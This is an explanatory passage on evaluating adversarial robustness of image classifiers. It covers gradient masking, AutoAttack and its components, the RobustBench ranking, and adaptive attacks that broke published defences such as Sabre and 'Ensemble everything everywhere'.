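Defense-GAN, the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, uses a similar idea. It trains a generator, a network that turns lists of numbers into images, to produce handwritten digits. For each input, the defence searches for the closest generated digit and classifies that instead. Athalye and colleagues tried a third remedy, reparameterisation, in which the attack searches over the generator's input numbers instead of the pixels. The attack then considers only images that the generator can produce, which a perfect version of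 the defence would leave unchanged. Its gradient doesn't vanish, because the attack passes through the generator only once.

This search always found adversarial examples, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier required. But the real Defense-GAN finds the closest digit only approximately, and its errors changed the adversarial images enough to make them harmless. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%. The defence's remaining accuracy on MNIST therefore came partly from its imprecision, which is a poor reason to trust it against a better attack.

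The seventh paper studied the properties of adversarial examples rather than proposing a defence, but it included a way of detecting them from the distances between an image and its neighbours inside the network. Gradient attacks on the detector failed because an image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues used no knowledge of the detector and attacked the classifier until it was wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

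### Warning signs an engineer can check

Some results would be impossible if the attack found every adversarial example. When one of them appears, the attack has missed some, and gradient masking is a likely reason.

A single-step attack should not beat a multi-step one. Both search the same ball, but the multi-step attack can adjust its direction after each step. If the multi-step attack does worse, it has probably become stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the model's loss at every step for a single image and trying a smaller step size if the attack isn't making steady progress.

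A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since an attacker with the weights could run the black-box attack too. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign of hidden gradients in its inventors' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for another model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports the same pattern for an MNIST network trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM succeeded 10% of the time when computed on the network itself and 39% when computed on a substitute.

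Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, because random changes affect the scores far less. If 100,000 random samples within the bound include an error, errors there probably aren't very rare, and an attack with a working gradient should find one. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with random points far from the image and limiting the search to smaller changes each time one causes an error. They suggest doing this for about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples.

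Finally, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it could turn the image into a genuine member of another class. If it doesn't, the search is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. Defense-GAN reported an attack of this kind that fooled its strongest model less than 5% of the time, which could have been taken as proof that the attack was broken.

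These signs reveal a weak test, but they don't prove that a model has no robustness. For example, random search did slightly better than PGD on the MNIST challenge model from Mądry's group, but the model still classified more than 88% of the attacked digits correctly. The engineer should improve the attack and see how far the score falls.

A test without any of these signs can still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist. Randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks, so a black-box attack may fail along with the white-box one, and the comparison will look normal. The checks also require running both attacks. "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" tested only a single-step attack, so it had no multi-step result for comparison.

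Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They compare it to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If the defenders change the defence in response, they need a new attack for the new version. Many later defenders ran adaptive attacks on their own work, but other researchers still broke their defences.

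## AutoAttack and the public ranking of robust models, 2020 to 2026

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and two experts may get different results on the same defence. Croce and Hein found that even defenders who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could test their models badly, and they blamed the need to adjust attacks by hand for each new defence. In 2020 they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimum test that anyone could run on almost any model. The user chooses the norm and the budget, and the other settings stay the same from model to model.

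### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, regardless of how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising.

Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, which is long enough to carry a colour value from one side of the ball to the other. For each update, it takes an ordinary PGD step from the current point xᵗ and clips the result to the allowed region, which gives a point z. It then adds three quarters of that move to a quarter of the previous move, and clips again:

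xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + 0.75 (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

The last term is the momentum. It keeps some of the earlier direction, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve its step. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores with long steps for a while and can then shorten them more and more often. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

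- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept the same step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss it has found hasn't risen since then.

The 75% rule alone would miss some cycles. If the loss rose on four steps out of five and fell all the way back on the fifth, the attack would pass that rule without making progress. But its best loss would stay the same, which would trigger a halving of the step size. After each halving, the attack continues from the best point it has found.

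In the two-pixel example, PGD with a step of 0.25 ended up alternating between gains of 1.25 and 1.3125. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.125 and go back to the best point, where δ₂ is 0.25. The gradient for that pixel is 2 − 6 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the next step moves it up to 0.375. Leaving the momentum aside, the gain becomes

1 + 2 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.375² = 1.3281

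Another halving takes δ₂ to 0.3125 and the gain to 1.3320, and the true maximum is 1.3333.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models when the attacks maximised cross-entropy, and on 37 when they maximised the margin. The average improvement was small. Under cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, less than one point below the fixed-step version that did best most often. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size, making a difference of more than four points on these models.

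The automatic step is still useful because the best fixed step varied a lot between models, and a tester doesn't know in advance which to choose. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. An attack with steps that long is close to a random search guided by gradients, so these models probably had misleading gradients.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

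Large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a 2019 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, so PGD hardly worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

The margin avoids the vanishing gradient but still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits, and called the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

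DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier example of logits 10, 8, 2 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss is

−(10 − 8) / (10 − 2) = −0.25

Multiplying by ten leaves it at −(100 − 80) / (100 − 20) = −0.25, but changes the margin from −2 to −20 and the cross-entropy from 0.13 to about two billionths.

The ratio loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive only when it is wrong. To raise the loss, an attack has to bring the second-highest class score close to the correct class's score while the third-highest stays further below. The loss therefore favours points where a single wrong class is close to overtaking the correct one.

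A targeted attack needs a slightly different denominator. Suppose the correct class has the highest logit, 10, and the attacker's target has the third highest, 2. The plain formula gives −(10 − 2) / (10 − 2) = −1. The loss stays at −1 while the target remains third, so its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein replaced the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. If the fourth is 1, the loss becomes −8 / 8.5, or about −0.94, and it rises as the target's logit rises.

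With ordinary PGD, the ratio loss and the margin loss did about equally well on average, at 50.47% and 50.42%. But the ratio loss fails less badly. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

### Four attacks, any one of which is enough

AutoAttack combines two Auto-PGD attacks with two older methods:

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
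|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss towards any wrong class | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the ratio loss | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes to square patches, using only the model's scores | Up to 5,000 queries |

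FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current point and moves toward the nearest point on it. It succeeds if the resulting change is within the budget. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the three white-box attacks have no useful gradient to follow.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 in ImageNet. Targeting one class at a time usually made the attack stronger, even though any error counts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted ratio-loss attack beat the untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 models. Switching to the targeted attack lowered one model's robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. An untargeted search tends to move toward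 the highest-scoring wrong class at each step, even if the boundary with another class is easier to reach.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, because a single adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness. Averaging the attacks' scores would hide such failures. The Pang model from the first section would average 31%, although the ratio-loss attack broke it on every image. Croce and colleagues mention averaging over attacks among the known faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

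AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final score is the same as if every attack had run on every image, but testing weak models takes much less computation. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes for 13 models at the usual l-infinity budgets. AutoAttack needed an average of 192 passes per image on a model with no robustness and 6,691 on one of the most robust.

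Each of the four attacks sometimes fails badly. On its worst model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the ratio-loss attack, which makes it the safest choice for an engineer who can run only one.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l2. They used public weights where they could, asked the papers' authors for others, and retrained some models from their code. Several authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, so the sample may over-represent better-documented defences.

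Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a published figure of 52.81%, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack. The published evaluation used 200 steps of PGD with 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradients per image, so AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of it with a small fraction of the computation.

The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. Of the remaining 35 models, 31 lost less than 6 points. The published numbers were therefore a mixture of fairly accurate figures and very inaccurate ones, and a reader couldn't tell which were which.

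The errors were large enough to reorder the ranking. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest published score, 68.7%, fell to 36.45% and finished 17th. The 2017 model from Mądry's group lost 3 points but rose from 17th place to 10th, because seven newer models with higher published scores turned out to be less robust.

Two models from 2020 show why the set needs different kinds of attack. One, the Pang model, was trained with an alternative to cross-entropy. The other, by Xiao and colleagues, uses layers that keep only their k strongest signals and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to the output even a short distance away.

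| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Pang model | Xiao model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Published robust accuracy | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 18.50% |

On the Pang model, the black-box Square Attack did far better than cross-entropy Auto-PGD, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

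FAB didn't fool the Xiao model on any image, and Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on this model. Accuracy under all four combined was 18.50%, but it fell to 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts. AutoAttack had exposed most of the error in the published score but still overstated the model's robustness by at least 10 points.

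Square Attack, which is black-box, also found at least as many errors as each of the other three attacks on all nine MNIST models, including adversarially trained ones. This contradicts the expectation that white-box attacks find more errors than black-box ones, though the gaps were often only a few points.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomized defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and accepted a change from Square Attack only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can undo the misclassification. In all nine test cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been published, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven of them.

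Models with a certified accuracy give some idea of how close AutoAttack gets to the true worst case. For one MNIST model at a budget of 0.3, a proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true figure lies between the two, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. A small CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's ranking has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack. These networks were designed to be easy to certify, however, and AutoAttack may come closer to the worst case on them than on other models.

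### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

The list of AutoAttack results grew into RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues started in 2020. Researchers who enter a model must have a public paper and share the weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Researchers who can't share the weights yet may submit their own AutoAttack result, which the organisers mark as unverified.

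The organisers exclude three types of defence, which closely match the forms of gradient masking found in the 2018 conference papers:

- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient-free attacks are generally weaker, and BPDA needs a different replacement function for each defence, which makes a standard test impossible.
- **Models that use random numbers.** Averaging the gradients doesn't always produce a strong attack. The same image may also get different predictions on different runs, so robust accuracy would need another definition.
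- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for every input**, such as searching for a cleaner version of the image. Computing a gradient through the whole search is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argued that defences of these kinds, unless they come with a proof, often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admitted that the rules could bias the ranking, since a good defence that needs randomness can't enter. They preferred a reliable test of fewer models to an unreliable test of all models, and said they would relax the rules if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded types. A high rank therefore means that a model did well among the defences AutoAttack can test.

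The Xiao model met all three rules, but AutoAttack still somewhat overestimated its robustness. The organisers lowered its score to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 random starts. They then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved.

RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from outside attackers, and the ranking has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, which the website calls the "best known robust accuracy". The website treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Accepting outside results also guards against models that resist AutoAttack in particular, whether or not their designers intended this.

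Another benefit is a shared library of trained models, which lets an attacker load dozens of robust models with a couple of lines of code. Researchers used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known sets of models, including the MIT challenge models. Croce and colleagues worried that some attacks had become specialised to these models, since the best attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge model differed by only 0.03 or 0.04 points.

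### The ranking in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for a budget of 8/255 had 98 robust models. The record rose as follows, using the lowest accuracy known for each model:

| Year | Model trained by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 79th |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 36th |
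| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% | 13th |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% | 11th |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 4th |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1st |

Croce and colleagues noted that the leading models of their time were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved by extra data and better ways of choosing the final weights. The 2023 record-holder trained on 50 million computer-generated images, and the 2024 one trained on 300 million. No model in the ranking is newer than 2024.

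If models were ranked by AutoAttack score alone, the leader would be a network with MeanSparse, an add-on for networks already trained to be robust. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal signals around their average values. Adding it to the 2024 record-holder raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack with both versions of Auto-PGD and BPDA then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network scored under AutoAttack without the add-on.

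The same thing happened with two more models. With MeanSparse, the 2023 record-holder's robust accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack, then fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. For the leading model in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, it went from 42.67% to 44.78% and then to 42.25%. Because MeanSparse removes small variations, it also blocks small changes from passing through, which leaves little or no gradient. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore looks like gradient masking. The automatic warning didn't catch this because it appears only if Square Attack does better than the white-box attacks.

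A 2021 defence, which added a block based on differential equations to that year's record-holder, fell further. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the original network lowered its score to 64.20%, again below that of the model without the addition. When a defence adds a part to an existing model, an engineer can run this test with almost no extra work by attacking the original and trying the resulting examples on the new version.

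Only four of the 98 ranked models have a best known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score: the two with MeanSparse, the one with differential equations and the Xiao model. For 82 models the two figures are identical. These results support AutoAttack as a test of ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers may never have tried a serious adaptive attack on many of these models.

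The overall score can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under l-infinity attacks. More robust models tended to have smaller differences between classes, with some exceptions.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, which RobustBench's figures don't show. It compares each model in the ranking with ordinary image classifiers, which have no adversarial training. Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores alone and so names the larger MeanSparse model as the most robust, with 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, or 64 errors per 1,000 clean images compared with five.

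The 98 models had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, or 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. The ten most robust models averaged 5.85 points below it. The smallest gap was 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and the largest was 54.77 points, for the small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24%.

Some of this gap comes from the newer and better designs of the best ordinary classifiers, not from robustness. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average gap shrank to 7.59 points. Bunzel used a related design for 55 of the 96 models because there was no published figure for the exact one. Among the 41 exact matches, the average gap was 7.92 points.

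Robust models lose more accuracy on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 the average gap to the best ordinary classifier was 29.47 points, and on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it was 17.88. When the comparison was with ordinary classifiers of similar design, the gaps were 17.47 and 8.52 points.

Robustness and clean accuracy can improve together over time. The 2024 record-holder is 6.5 points more accurate than the 2017 model on clean images and almost 30 points more accurate on attacked ones. But at any given time, the most robust models have been less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary models.

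The choice of comparison has a large effect on the decision to use a robust model. The break-even calculation from the second section can be repeated with the 2024 record-holder. Assume that all errors are equally bad and that an ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Against the 99.5% classifier, the robust model loses 5.82 points on clean images and gains 73.71 on attacked ones, so it is worthwhile once attackers supply more than

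5.82 / (5.82 + 73.71) = 7.3%

of the images. RobustBench's own undefended model has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Against that model, the loss is only 1.10 points and the break-even point is 1.5%. A company that could deploy the best ordinary classifier should use the higher figure. A lower true robust accuracy than 73.71% would raise both.

### Measuring the whole curve

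RobustBench measures each model at only one budget, and AutoAttack doesn't show how many more errors a better attack would find. Scionis and colleagues tried to solve both problems in July 2026. Their attacks search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, which gives the curve of robust accuracy against ε described in the first section.

To judge an attack, they first run a large pool of attacks on a model and keep the smallest successful change for each image, whichever attack found it. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest that the pool can produce. They then compare areas. Let ρ₀ be the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, A the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the frontier. The attack's optimality index is

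(ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

For example, suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at 20/255. Measured in steps of 1/255, the full rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the area under the frontier is 8 and the area under the attack's curve is 8.1, the index is (18 − 8.1) / (18 − 8) = 9.9 / 10, or 99%. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

They used 17 models to choose a combination of attacks, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the index most per unit of computation. They then tested the combination on 13 other models, with 1,000 images for each. The largest version used up to 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines.

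For l-infinity changes, the new combination equalled or beat AutoAttack's index on 10 of the 13 models. It averaged 99.57%, compared with about 99.2% for AutoAttack, and the difference was less than one point on every model. Some of this difference could come from joining ten points with straight lines.

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, AutoAttack was slightly better. The new combination beat it on only one of the 13 models and tied with it on four. On average, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points more. Scionis and colleagues point out that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they had chosen their combination for its performance over whole curves.

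Together, the results suggest that AutoAttack is close to the best that current gradient attacks can do on standard robust models, at least for l-infinity changes, but they don't show that it is close to the true worst case. The frontier depends on the attacks in the pool. All of them were white-box attacks that use gradients, and two of the main ones were adapted from Auto-PGD. If a model hides its gradients, the whole pool may fail in the same way, and every attack could still have an index near 100%. Scionis and colleagues say that their method doesn't faithfully test such defences.

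The curves are more useful for comparing models. Scionis and colleagues score each defence by the area under its curve, relative to a frontier that takes the most robust model for each image. Among 20 CIFAR-10 models, a network by Gowal and colleagues scored highest for l-infinity changes, with 87.7%, followed by two others with 83.8% and 83.7%. At the standard budget of 8/255, however, those two each had a robust accuracy of 67.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 66.5% for the Gowal network. An engineer who cares only about changes of up to 8/255 would still do better with one of those two, because the area also rewards robustness to larger changes.

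Models seem to swap places beyond the standard budget less often under l-infinity limits than under l2. Scionis and colleagues found only one l-infinity pair, on ImageNet, whose order reversed at an ε larger than the standard one. Under l2 limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Changing the norm affects the ranking even more. The Gowal network ranked first under l-infinity but 16th of 20 under l2.

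Comparing curves can also save computation. Running more attacks can lower a model's curve but never raise it, so if a short test of a new model gives a curve below an existing model's curve from the full test, further testing can't put the new model ahead. Scionis and colleagues rejected one model this way after 4,000 passes per image instead of 12,000. A short test can't show that a new model is better, because a stronger attack might still lower its curve.

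## Defences broken by attacks designed for them, 2020 to 2026

An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence, unlike AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no researchers who proposed a defence in 2017 ran adaptive attacks on it, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the better-tested defences were robust, they attacked thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences.

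Tramèr and colleagues found that all thirteen defences they tested were weaker than their inventors had claimed. They chose the defences before they knew the results and reported every one, so they didn't select only the failures. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the findings. Most of the teams had tried adaptive attacks of their own, though according to the study, four of the papers contain no such test.

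### How to design an attack for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues first read each defence's paper and code, and wrote down guesses about why the original attack might have failed. They tested the guesses with small experiments, such as running PGD for longer or trying random noise. Then they chose a loss and a method of maximising it, and revised both as they learned more.

They wanted a loss that is high exactly when the attack succeeds, which they call a consistent loss. With an inconsistent one, even a perfect search can return an image that doesn't fool the defence. Cross-entropy has this fault when there are more than two classes, as the two-candidate example in the first section showed. Defences with several parts make the fault more likely, because the attack has to beat all the parts at once.

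Tramèr and colleagues also kept their attacks simple. One of the thirteen defences rejects an image if a little noise changes the model's output too much, or if the image is too far from the decision boundary. Its inventors attacked it with a sum of four losses, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr's team used PGD to make an image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the straight line back to the original for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defence rejected none of the altered images.

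### A loss based on the wrong detector

Another defence adds ten detectors to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, one for each class. Adversarial training teaches each detector to give high scores to genuine images of its class and low scores to altered images of other classes. When the classifier predicts "dog", the dog detector scores the image, and the defence rejects it if the score is below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues admired the defence for its simplicity and its inventors' sensible adaptive attack, and at first expected it to resist attack.

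The inventors' attack had two stages. It raised the margin until the classifier was wrong, then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes:

max_{i≠y} hᵢ(x′)

Here hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i, and y is the correct class. But the defence uses only the detector for the class the classifier predicts. Suppose the attack has made the classifier classify a cat as a dog, the threshold is 0, the dog detector gives −3 and the truck detector gives −1. The loss is the truck score, −1, so the attack tries to raise that score. Even if it raised the truck score to 5, the defence would reject the image, because the dog score is still below the threshold.

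Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t in advance. Their attack raises the target's logit until it is slightly above all the others, then raises hₜ, the only detector score that matters. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a budget of 8/255, with the threshold set so that the defence wrongly rejects 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

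The same paper had a second version of the defence, which drops the classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The inventors again attacked it by raising the highest wrong score, which can increase the loss without changing the prediction. If the correct detector gives 4 and the best rival 1, adding 5 to both raises the loss from 1 to 6, but the correct detector still wins. A loss that compares the target class's score with the highest of the others avoids this problem, and using it lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

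Some of that 37% is probably real robustness. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the design seemed likely to hide gradients.

### Imitating an ordinary image

The second case is a detector called "The Odds are Odd". It adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks:

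score = (lead on the image) − (average lead after adding noise)

The lead is the difference between the two classes' logits. The defence rejects the image if the score for any other class is above a threshold. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

A made-up example shows why the usual attacks trigger the defence. Suppose the threshold is 3, and noise reduces the lead on an ordinary photograph from 8 to 7, for a score of 1. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction is wrong, so it might produce an image with a lead of 40 that noise cuts to 15, for a score of 25. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, so its image might have a lead of 0.5. Noise would often restore the correct class, taking the average lead to −5 and the score to 5.5. The defence would reject both attacked images.

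The inventors knew that the noise could make an attack's gradients unreliable, so they averaged PGD's gradients over many noise samples. This made the wrong prediction hold up better under noise, but PGD's loss still rewarded an abnormally large lead for the wrong class, which is what the detector checked for.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for an ordinary lead instead. They took an unaltered image xₜ from another class and changed the image under attack until its logits were as close as possible to those of xₜ:

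minimise Σⱼ (zⱼ(x′) − zⱼ(xₜ))²

If this sum reaches zero, the classifier assigns the altered image to the other class by the same margin as it would a genuine photograph. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detector caught none. Averaging had helped the detector's inventors much less because they had applied it to the wrong loss.

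### Small repairs to the other tests

Several of the remaining defences fell to less inventive changes. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity limits:

| Defence | Budget | Original accuracy under attack | After the new attack | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged the slope over 20,000 nearby points |
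| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% | Longer steps, more of them, and a second kind of attack |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Removed unstable arithmetic and attacked each wrong class |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Averaged over the defence's random choices |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients at each step instead of averaging finished attacks |

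The diverse ensemble is the most embarrassing of these cases, because breaking it required no understanding of how it worked. The original evaluation used several attacks, but they were nearly identical, and each took only ten short steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%.

The mixup defence still scored 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network inside it scored 42.5% on its own, so the defence added only 1.4 percentage points.

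Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defenders already had all the techniques they needed but weren't applying them thoroughly. This is a fair reading of the table, though it fits the two detectors less well, because someone had to notice what the loss was actually rewarding.

### Defences that failed in 2024

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. When an attacker started from a blank image and changed it to push the model's prediction towards "cat", the result had cat-like features. This unusual evidence favoured the defence because robust models often behave this way, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

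Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. They replaced the network's last layer and retrained it so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the attack's bound. A sound attack should find one for every image, but the original attack did so for only 60% of them.

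They traced much of the problem to the step that combines the layers' predictions. It rescales the scores twice and then, for each class, takes the third-highest score across the layers. They swapped this step for a plain average, attacked the altered model, and tried the resulting images on the real one. Accuracy at 8/255, on 100 test images, fell in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
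| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With a sample of 100 images, the result is uncertain by a few points, which is small compared with a fall of 51. Plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack here, probably because its many steps reduced the effect of the noise. RobustBench excludes random defences, so it would not have ranked this model.

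The attackers made a mistake too, which Fort found. In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages and limited each stage's change relative to the previous stage's output, so the total change could far exceed 8/255. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the original defence. Any engineer can take this precaution with little effort.

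Sabre, a defence that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it, appeared at a top security conference in 2024. Its inventors reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed impossible results in the paper, including an accuracy of about 93% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. The original test had wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced its usable gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0%.

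The inventors then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision:

- They added a rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini put BPDA around it, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
- They rounded signals inside the filter to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and the apparent accuracy 90%. Carlini switched off the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the test. Accuracy was 0%.
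- They removed the rounding. PGD now *raised* accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

BPDA weakened the attack on the original code but made the attack on the first revision work. A fixed rule about when to use it would therefore have failed on one of the two versions.

Diffusion-based purification is difficult to evaluate mostly because of the computation involved. The defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works in many small steps. To get the exact gradient, an attack has to work back through every step, which takes a lot of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a less demanding approximation of the process and found PGD more effective than AutoAttack. A year later, *ADBM* (2024) concluded that the adaptive tests of DiffPure, a leading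 defence of this kind, were still too weak. Its attack computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, and averaged over many random runs. An engineer without the memory or time to do this would have reported a higher robustness score.

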